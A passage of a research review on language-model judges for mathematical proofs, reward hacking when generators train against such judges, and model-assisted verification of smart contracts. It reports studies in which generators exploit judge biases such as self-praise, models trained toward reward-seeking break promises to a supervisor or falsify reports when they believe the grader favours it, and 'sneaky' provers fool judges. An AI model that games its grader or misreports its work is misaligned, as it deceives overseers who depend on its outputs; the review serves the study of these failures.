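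Avoiding a mistake also seems to be a different skill from noticing one. Only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs had mainly structural errors, yet it accepted 25 proofs with such errors by other models. MiniMax observed that a capable judge may fill in a missing step itself, which could explain some of these cases.

### LeanPRM: Lean as a source of labels

Training a better judge takes labelled proofs, and labelling is slow. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, needed more than 500 hours of human work to label the steps of just 200 contest solutions. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, published in October 2026, have Lean do most of the labelling. Their procedure combines formal checking with a trained judge:

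1. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of ordinary mathematics paired with Lean code that carries it out. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so it can't repair its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the code. The steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect.
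3. A second model call reads Lean's error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. It gets one chance to fix faulty code. If the whole proof compiled, it checks that the sentences match the code.

This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps and no human labels. The judge sees only the theorem and the sentences, never the Lean code. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

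$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and $V$ is 1 if its overall verdict is right. Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong and the judge flags only the final one. Then $R_c$ is 1 and $R_i$ is 0.5, and the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. A judge that labels every step correct gets nothing.

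Training raised the share of 200 held-out proofs in which a 4-billion-parameter model labelled every step correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same amount of training on PRM800K, an older collection of about 800,000 human step labels, raised it to only 60.3%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to solve problems instead of judging proofs. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score as a judge barely changed, at 48.3%. Kong and colleagues' correlations also suggest that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model a good judge, but this experiment is more direct evidence.

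The practical benefit is smaller so far. When choosing among 16 human-graded proofs of an olympiad problem, the trained judge picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

### Noisy labels

Lean checks the code reliably, but the code can fail even when the sentence next to it is correct. To find out how often this happened, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs without seeing their labels. The model disagreed with the label on only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

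In a second audit, Claude Opus 5 judged individual steps that Lean had rejected. When the recorded cause was a problem with the formalization, such as a rewrite rule applied in the wrong direction, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, depending on the type of error. The researchers removed all proofs whose first failure was of this kind. They kept those with apparent mathematical errors, even though Claude Opus 5 had judged 13 out of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest categories of these errors.

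If those categories are typical, around four in ten of the remaining proofs labeled wrong may be correct. The true figure could be lower, since Claude Opus 5 can overlook errors too. Training on such labels still clearly helped. But the held-out proofs come from the same process, so a perfect judge probably couldn't score 100% on them.

The benchmark appears to mislabel step 5 of one proof as the first error. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers into 512 classes so that the product of any two in the same class is a square. Step 5 repeatedly removes two numbers from the same class, which is possible as long as more than 512 numbers remain. This is a valid way to find the claimed number of pairs.

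The real gap seems to be in step 6, which treats the square roots of the pairs' products as all different, even though 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 have the same root. The gap is easy to fix, because two pairs with the same root already give a fourth power. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, so they got no credit for the proof. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues present this proof as one that all four commercial models got wrong and a longer-trained version of their judge labelled correctly.

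### Results on newer models

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested these judges on Hard2Verify and on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded proofs of 30 olympiad-level problems. The judges had no reference solutions. The scores on those two sets are balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates:

| Judge (October 2026) | LeanPRM's held-out proofs, every step right | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
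|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| 4B model trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| 4B model trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 |

The small judge comes close to the commercial models on LeanPRM's own test, where it beats Claude Sonnet 5, but it is at least 14 points behind all of them on IMO-GradingBench. The outside tests deserve more weight, because the small judge learned the labelling conventions of its own test during training.

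Claude Fable 5.1's balanced accuracy of 85.4 isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.5-xhigh's 76.1 on AdvancedMathBench, because the proofs are different and Kong and colleagues deliberately picked ones that were hard to judge. Only about 30% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench are fully correct, so if Claude Fable 5.1 were equally likely to misjudge a correct proof and a wrong one, about 71% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

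Scores on Hard2Verify show no clear progress over the past year. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on it in October 2025, and GPT-5 scored 89.7, more than any model in the table. Because the prompts differed, this shows how much a score can depend on the set-up, not that newer models are worse. GPT-5's published averages imply error rates of about 6% and 14%, but we can't tell from them which rate is for right solutions and which is for wrong ones. Weaker judges tended to label almost every step as correct. GPT-4.1's averages imply that it accepted about 80% of the wrong solutions and rejected about 2% of the right ones.

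### Judges with a marking scheme

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges accepted many wrong proofs even with a rubric or a reference solution. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Seven models then judged the same proofs using a detailed rubric for each problem. One published rubric, for example, lists the key steps of a valid proof.

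GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that expert graders had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. These results are from February 2026, and the models are now old. The judges also had to give a score before explaining it, which may have made judges that reason in their written answers less accurate.

Average grades hide many of these errors. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all proofs and the experts passed 67.7%. Its false acceptance rate implies that about one in six of the proofs it passed was wrong, but it also failed some correct ones, which kept its pass rate closer to the experts'.

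Whether the models scored proofs too high or too low also depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave scores about 0.15 too low, apparently because they marked proofs down for skipping standard steps that experts also skip. A single correction for leniency would therefore make scores less accurate in some fields.

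*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench. The paper's own automatic grader, unlike a universal verifier, receives reference solutions and grading guidelines. In November 2025 it graded proofs by 14 models, and the models' average grades correlated with the averages from human graders at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. That is good enough to rank models, but errors on single proofs can cancel out in an average, and Luong and colleagues still recommend that humans check individual grades.

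### How far experts agree

All these error rates are calculated on the assumption that expert labels are correct. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues published 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors. Two human graders gave the same mark out of 7 to 58% of the solutions, and their marks were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models tested reached this level of agreement.

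Experts agree less about why a proof fails. Several people independently graded answers to 18 research-level questions for *IMProofBench* (2025). They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Graders sometimes marked an answer wrong without knowing that a theorem it cited exists. So some of the judges' apparent errors are probably human errors. But human error can hardly explain why a judge accepts 62% of the wrong proofs, especially when experts have written down what is wrong with each one.

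### Research mathematics

There is less evidence about new mathematics, where a universal verifier would be most valuable. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tests whether models can prove lemmas (small supporting theorems) from recent papers, using a model judge that does not see the original proof. In September 2025, mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that models had accepted when judging their own work. They confirmed 83% of the proofs accepted by GPT-5, 80% of those accepted by DeepSeek-R1 and 67% of those accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

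GPT-5 had accepted only 12.3% of its proofs of about 240 lemmas, or roughly 30. If 83% of these were correct, GPT-5 had accepted about five wrong proofs. Assuming most of the 210 or so rejected proofs were wrong, its false acceptance rate was only around 2%. This is much lower than the rates on AdvancedMathBench, probably in part because a weak prover writes many proofs that are easy to reject. Still, about one in six accepted proofs was wrong, because correct proofs were so rare.

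In a later round, on lemmas from April 2026, the number of proofs accepted depended heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 wrote proofs of 120 lemmas. As a judge, it accepted 49 of them, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 therefore disagreed on at least 30 proofs, and one of them was wrong each time. Peyronnet and colleagues expect the newer judges to be at least as reliable as those from 2025, but they had no human reviews of this round to confirm it.

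Stricter procedures have done well in small tests without reference proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026), ordinary GPT-5.4 judges repeatedly accepted invalid proofs. An agent that enforced strict rules at each step caught all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected one valid proof because a condition, read literally, allowed certain matrix entries to be zero, while the human expert had assumed they were positive.

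*TCSAlgBench* (September 2026), a test on theoretical computer science, required at least two of three GPT-5.5 judges to approve a proof. All 10 proofs that passed were correct. This is encouraging, but with only 10 proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence).

*SnapJudge* (October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from withdrawn machine-learning submissions. The model rated how serious each proof's problems were. In pairs of one proof in which reviewers had found a flaw and one they had called correct, the flawed proof got the worse rating 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The sample had only 17 flawed proofs and 13 controls, and the prompt stated that every proof had a problem.

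### Provers that admit failure

Accepted proofs are also more trustworthy when provers submit fewer wrong ones. BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), measures whether a model will claim to have proved something false. It tests provers, not judges, but it has results for newer models than most of the tests above.

In the current version, the false statements come from claims that recent papers refuted, such as a disproved conjecture. One question asks the model to try to prove that a certain kind of finite group exists. A response gets:

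- 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement
- 1 point for quietly proving a different statement
- 2 points for admitting that the proof is incomplete or that the statement had to change
- 3 points for saying that the statement is false

A language model grades the responses, but it doesn't have to check difficult mathematics, because every claimed proof must be wrong. It agreed with a human grader on 95 of 100 responses.

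On the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%. A model that always declined to answer would score 66.7%, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro (58.0%) or Gemini 4 Argon (39.8%). On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and reported that it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91.

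This kind of honesty would raise the base rate of correct proofs. If nine in ten submitted proofs were right, about 96% of those accepted would be right, even at GPT-5.5-xhigh's error rates on AdvancedMathBench. However, the remaining wrong proofs would be ones a strong prover believed were right, and those might be harder for a judge to catch.

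## What happens when a model is trained against its judge

Tests on a fixed set of proofs measure how well a judge grades outputs from a generator that was not trained against it. During training, each update makes the generator more likely to produce outputs that score well, including those that score well only because the judge is wrong.

Sceptics of model judges worry most about training against them. A judge is a learned approximation of what people mean by good work, so it will overrate some outputs, and training will favour those along with the good ones. Sceptics also worry that a judge and a generator from the same family of models will make the same mistakes. Both learned from much the same text, so the judge may accept a false step for the same reason the generator wrote it.

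### Why a good test result isn't enough

Suppose 10% of a generator's answers to a hard problem are right. The judge gives these 8 out of 10 and most wrong answers 3, but 1% of all answers contain an error the judge doesn't detect and look so thorough that they get 9. If the judge passes every answer that scores above 5, its verdict is correct for 99% of randomly chosen answers.

Now suppose the generator writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

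| Answers written | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 10% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 59% |
| 30 | 8.1 | 71% |
| 100 | 8.6 | 37% |
| 500 | 9.0 | 1% |

Selection helps at first because it picks out right answers from the ordinary wrong ones. But with 100 answers, the chance that at least one contains the hidden error is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and then one of those answers is selected. The score keeps rising throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A test on 200 random answers would include only about two with the hidden error, so the judge would look excellent.

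Over many updates, training pushes a model in the same direction as picking the best of 500 answers. Real reward models show a similar turning point. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that training too long against a learned reward model lowers the score from a more reliable one.

### Scores that rise without the quality

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in training with rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the generator's responses using the same rubrics, but these scores were not used in training.

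With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, among criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

Part of this increase could have come from real improvements running out, which would leave errors as a larger share of the new credits. But the generator's score on the HealthBench medical benchmark also fell after peaking at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

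With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the training score and the panel's score rose together, and the HealthBench score improved until the end of training. The panel still rejected 15–21% of newly credited criteria in medicine and 19–28% in science, but these shares did not grow. On medical responses from the untrained generator, GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini, which was a less reliable judge during training.

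Even the stronger judge did not ensure better answers, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the three-model panel compared medical responses from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B, it preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but the untrained model's response on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness.

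About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only about 9% went to avoiding faults or to claims whose truth the judge had to check. The responses grew much longer during training and contained more false claims. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter responses from before training is fairly convincing.

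### Planting a bias on purpose

It is hard to tell which of a real judge's many biases a generator is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one themselves. Their training reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and 0 otherwise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four such biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the biased score kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell.

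The damage also appeared in benchmark scores. Training on medical conversations without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The model took much longer to exploit some biases than others. On the instruction-following dataset, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words at about step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. If the self-praise run had stopped at step 400, the judge would probably have seemed safe. Early in training, the favoured words had been slightly more common in good responses than in poor ones, so ordinary training reinforced them, whereas self-praise had been more common in poor responses.

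Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without reward hacking, the model rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance and needed more time to discover it. A real judge's biases are probably weaker than a bonus of 0.5, so reward hacking might take even longer to appear, but a generator has many chances to find those biases during long training.

Developers can check whether the generator is exploiting the training judge's errors by scoring its outputs with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger model from a different family. A training judge that is always half a point too generous raises every score equally, so that bias can't explain why its scores rise during training while the second judge's fall. The comparison can still miss errors that both judges make.

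### Shared blind spots

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The judges had given credit for meeting only part of a criterion (36%), for something they read into the response that it didn't state (35%), or for something merely related to the criterion (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly identical for both.

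The researchers take this as a sign of fundamental limits to checking rubrics rather than blind spots in particular models. But both judges are OpenAI models, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, described the mistakes before the researchers grouped them. The similarity could partly reflect that common origin. The NVIDIA proofs that judges from four companies overrated are better evidence that models from different companies share blind spots, but they covered only two problems.

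Reward hacking doesn't require the generator and judge to come from the same model family. Wang and colleagues found it when both were models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Mahmoud and colleagues found it when they trained a Qwen model against OpenAI's judges. Neither group compared a judge from the generator's family with an equally accurate judge from another, which would test the sceptics' claim directly. Choosing a judge from another family may remove some shared mistakes, but the generator can still exploit the judge's other mistakes.

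### Models that track the grader

Training can push a generator towards padded or flattering answers even if the generator has no concept of a judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether training also teaches models to act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

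The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority could be users or OpenAI's leadership, for example.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
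3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the styles they used.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants it and the other authority $D$ doesn't, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Suppose a model uses double quotes in 80% of its programs when it believes the grader prefers them and users don't, and in 30% when it believes users prefer them and the grader doesn't, a gap of 50 points in the grader's favour. The method usually gave the right answer on models the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular authority.

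Højmark and colleagues then applied it to four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with any other authority. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

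They also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep its word or break it to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

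In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The same gap widened in a test where the model could falsify reports.

The 9% is partly encouraging because the late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader cared about honesty. But its good behaviour then depends on what it believes about the grader, and might not last when nobody is grading. A reward-seeking model could also find a new judge's weaknesses faster. By reasoning about the judge, it might deliberately try self-praise, which the model in Wang and colleagues' experiment found only by trial and error.

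These results concern graders in general, not model judges in particular, and they may not hold for every model. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempt to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

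Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can benefit from all of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can benefit from at most 100 updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still benefit from all 10,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, this reward-seeking habit becomes dominant with enough variety in the tasks, even if it starts out very rare.

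This matters for universal verifiers because they are meant to make training possible in many more fields. But trying to do each task as intended also works across environments. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the judge rewards something other than the intended task, so a more accurate judge should reduce that advantage. The prediction is therefore no reason to avoid varied training, but if it holds, the judge's errors will do more harm.

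### Training the judge to keep up

One reply to the sceptics is that the judge doesn't have to stay fixed. In OpenAI's prover–verifier games of 2024, the prover, a strong GPT-4 model, wrote solutions to elementary-school maths problems, and a much weaker model judged them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, the prover alternated between a helpful role, which rewarded it for correct solutions that the judge rated highly, and a "sneaky" role, which rewarded it for wrong solutions that the judge rated highly.

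At first the sneaky prover fooled the judge easily, but the judge learned to spot subtler mistakes, and training ended when the prover could no longer fool it. The game also helped human evaluators, who made nearly twice as many errors on solutions by a model trained only for correctness as on solutions by a model trained in the game.

But the rewards depended on knowing which solutions were correct. That is easy for elementary-school maths, but most research proofs and essays have no correctness labels. A judge that withstands one prover may also fail against a stronger one.

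Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, apply a similar idea to biographies and computer programs. For each output, a critic names one likely fault, such as a wrong date or an input that would break the program. An outside validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0; otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic earns 0. The goal is

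$$\max_{\pi_g}\,\min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)],$$

where the generator $\pi_g$ writes output $a$ for prompt $s$, the critic $\pi_c$ chooses a requirement $c$ that the output may violate, and $R$ is 1 if the output meets the requirement. An output without faults passes whatever the critic picks, so a good enough critic makes it unnecessary to check every requirement.

RLAC raised the share of correct facts in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies from 65% to 89%. Training that checked every fact reached 87%, and training against a fixed reward model reached 72%.

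Wu and colleagues also tested keeping the critic frozen while the generator learned. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. The share could have fallen because the programs had fewer errors left, but the generator also improved less with the frozen critic, from 91.5% to 92.1% on the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 93.3% with the retrained one. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference between the two critics is about two problems.

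The biographies are better evidence. A smaller generator trained with the frozen critic got 82.5% of its facts right, slightly more than the 81.7% with the retrained critic. However, it did this by learning to write less, which gave the frozen critic fewer claims to challenge. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the retrained critic and 19.6 before any training.

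RLAC still depends on its validator, which checked biographies against Wikipedia. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the generator ended up slightly worse than before training. Real validators are much better than random, and RLAC still improved the generator's programming with a somewhat noisy one. But a universal verifier is supposed to work where there is no source like Wikipedia to settle disputes.

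Developers who retrain an ordinary judge on the generator's latest outputs face the same difficulty, because someone or something has to label those outputs. DeepSeek's models eventually did this labelling themselves. Meta-verification removed faults the models had invented but did not find faults they had missed.

### Stopping in time and checking from outside

Developers can also stop training before the judge becomes misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric $C$ in the generator's prompt, let it write responses $y$ to a question $x$, and calculate how probable the same responses would be without the rubric:

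$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big] \text{ per token}.$$

As the generator learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\Delta$ peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell. In all four main runs, the peak was within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's own score kept rising, so it didn't indicate when to stop. However, $\Delta$ can't be used to detect faults in the rubric, since it measures only how well the generator has learned to follow it.

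Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of criteria at every step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Unlike dropout, repair could in principle add a missing criterion.

Occasional checks by people seem a natural safeguard, but how many outputs they need to read depends on how common exploits are. If 5% of outputs exploit the judge, a person who reads 60 random outputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit. If only one output in 1,000 does, the person needs to read about 3,000 for the same chance. Reading outputs with suspiciously high scores would be more efficient. Rubicon's developers did this and found the flattery and self-praise that their veto now punishes. For proofs, a developer could translate a random sample into Lean and check them there, although a failed translation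 would not show that a proof was wrong.

None of these experiments measures how well such spot checks prevent reward hacking over a long run. Retraining the judge has more support, but Wu and colleagues tested it on models with at most 8 billion parameters and for about 16 rounds. OpenAI ran its prover–verifier games until the sneaky prover failed, but only on elementary-school maths. The stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment held up for five passes through the training questions. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in a major developer's own training run, that of o3, but did not test a remedy.

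## Smart contracts and program specifications

The critic in RLAC was useful only because a validator could check whether each fault it named was real. Software is a promising field for this kind of check because programmers can often state exactly what a program must do, and a computer can then run the program or check a proof about it.

Programmers use the word "contract" in two senses. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets such as cryptocurrency. Strangers can call its functions, and its developers can't correct the code after deployment, so mistakes can be very expensive. A program contract states what a function requires from its caller (the precondition) and what it guarantees in return (the postcondition). It is one kind of specification, and calling it a specification avoids confusion with smart contracts.

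A simple withdrawal function might have this specification:

```text
withdraw(account, amount)
    requires  amount <= balance[account]
    ensures   balance[account] == old(balance[account]) - amount

    balance[account] = balance[account] - amount
    return amount coins
```

Here `old` refers to the value before the call. If an account holds 10 coins and its owner withdraws 4, the new balance must be 6. Suppose the programmer forgets the line that reduces the balance. The owner receives 4 coins but the balance stays at 10, so the owner can keep withdrawing and take everyone else's money. This bug violates the postcondition the first time anyone withdraws more than zero coins.

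Strangers who call a smart contract may not respect a precondition, so the contract normally checks the condition itself and cancels the transaction if the check fails. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (Fu, Xu and Kim, 2025) gives a similar withdrawal function in the language Move, where the specification lists the conditions for cancelling as "abort conditions".

### The model gives the verdict

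Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025), in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, tested whether a language model can decide if a smart contract satisfies a given property. They took five programs in Solidity, the most widely used language for smart contracts, ranging from a 28-line bank to a 303-line lending service. They made up to 17 versions of each by introducing errors or other changes in behaviour, and paired the versions with properties written in ordinary English, such as "users' credits never add up to more than the bank holds".

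This gave 2,034 tasks, and the researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 667 of them. Each model read the code and the property, answered true, false or unknown, and described a violation if it answered false. The researchers worked out the right answers themselves and left out the tasks they were unsure about, which may have made the test somewhat easier.

GPT-5 was right on 92% of the tasks and GPT-4 on 63%. The table compares GPT-5 with two established formal tools, the Certora Prover and SolCMC, on the properties each tool can express. It excludes tasks where a tool gave no answer.

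| Tasks | Tool | Violated properties accepted | True properties rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 667 | GPT-5 | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| 494 that Certora can express | Certora | 24.5% | 22.2% |
| | GPT-5 | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| 254 that SolCMC can express | SolCMC | 12.8% | 25.8% |
| | GPT-5 | 13.8% | 5.2% |

The formal tools translate the program into logical formulas and solve those automatically, whereas Lean's kernel checks a finished proof. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate how Solidity behaves, which may partly explain why they made so many mistakes. The researchers also wrote the formal versions of the properties themselves, and specialists might have got better results from Certora.

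GPT-5's false acceptances mostly involved transfers that run another program's code, programs that destroy themselves and force their remaining money into another account, and numbers that grow too large for their storage. But it usually handled these features correctly, so an auditor can't avoid the errors by excluding certain kinds of code. In 271 of the 273 correct verdicts that the researchers read closely, the explanation had no logical errors.

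Suppose a project has 1,000 properties and 50 of them are false. At its overall error rates, GPT-5 would catch about 45 of the false ones and miss 5, but it would also reject about 70 true ones. An auditor would still have to investigate every alarm, and more than half of them would be false.

### A machine confirms the violation

A computer can take over that investigation if the model supplies an attack that runs. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) illustrates this with the rule that when one user withdraws money, nobody else's credit changes. The rule looks obviously true of the simple bank, because the withdrawal function changes only the caller's own entry.

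However, sending coins to a smart contract also runs that contract's code. An attacker's program can withdraw a coin and immediately pass it to a second program, which deposits it in the bank. This changes the second program's credit during the first one's withdrawal, so the rule is false, although nobody has lost any money. Certora wrongly reported the rule as true. GPT-5 identified the problem but only sketched the attack, so a person would have had to write and test the attacking programs.

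Neuroforger has the model write them instead. The user first states the violation in GATE, a specification language that extends Solidity with blanks for unknown programs, transactions and values. A shortened version for this rule could look like this:

```solidity
abstract contract[] helpers;      // blank: the attacker's programs
abstract transaction[] setup;     // blank: whatever happens first
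abstract address user;            // blank
abstract address sender;          // blank
abstract uint256 amount;          // blank

uint256 creditBefore = bank.credits(user);
vm.prank(sender);                 // makes sender the next caller
bank.withdraw(amount);
assert(sender != user);
assert(bank.credits(user) != creditBefore);
```

GPT-5 fills in the blanks, and a standard testing tool runs the result. If the withdrawal succeeds and both assertions hold, the violation is real. Otherwise, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a limit. A type check is meant to prevent the model from cheating, for example by putting a function call where a number belongs. The prototype leaves this check to the user, but no such cheating occurred in the experiments.

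GATE could express 22 of the bank's 27 properties, which gave 110 tasks. Neuroforger produced a working attack on 48 of the 53 false properties and never reported a violation of a true one. For one of the five it missed, an attack was impractical because it would have required 2²⁵⁶ − 1 function calls.

In the earlier study, GPT-5's unaided verdicts on the same bank were 95% accurate and Neuroforger's were 96% accurate. Running the attacks therefore barely changed overall accuracy, but it lets a user rely on every reported violation. When Neuroforger finds no attack, it answers "true?", with a question mark, because the model may have missed one. Excluding the impractical case, 4 of its 61 "true?" answers were wrong.

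This approach doesn't work for some rules, such as "users can always get their money out". Refuting that rule takes a proof that every possible sequence of actions fails, so running one failing sequence isn't enough.

### The model writes a proof

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, had language models write Lean proofs about smart contracts. Their system, EquiVM, works on bytecode, the low-level instructions that a blockchain runs. People usually read the source code, but a compiler bug can make the bytecode behave differently from it.

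The process has three steps:

1. A script drafts a specification in a language called Stele, usually from the source code. An AI agent completes the draft and compares it with the bytecode on random inputs.
2. An agent writes a Lean proof that the bytecode matches the specification for every possible call from every possible state.
3. Lean checks the proof.

To match, the bytecode and the specification must either leave all accounts in the same state and return the same data, or both cancel the call. The theorem makes an exception for calls that run out of gas, the budget a caller pays for computation. It also doesn't cover how much gas a call uses, the events it logs or the error messages it returns.

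Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou verified 35 smart contracts this way without changing their code, including core programs of large lending and exchange services. They measured nine of the hardest proofs in detail, all written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the tokens were cached input, which is text the model had already processed and could reuse with little computation.

| Smart contract | Human prompts | Hours | New input (million tokens) | Cached input (million) | Output (million) |
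|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | 2 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 88 | 0.5 |
| LlamaLend Vault | 1 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 159 | 0.8 |
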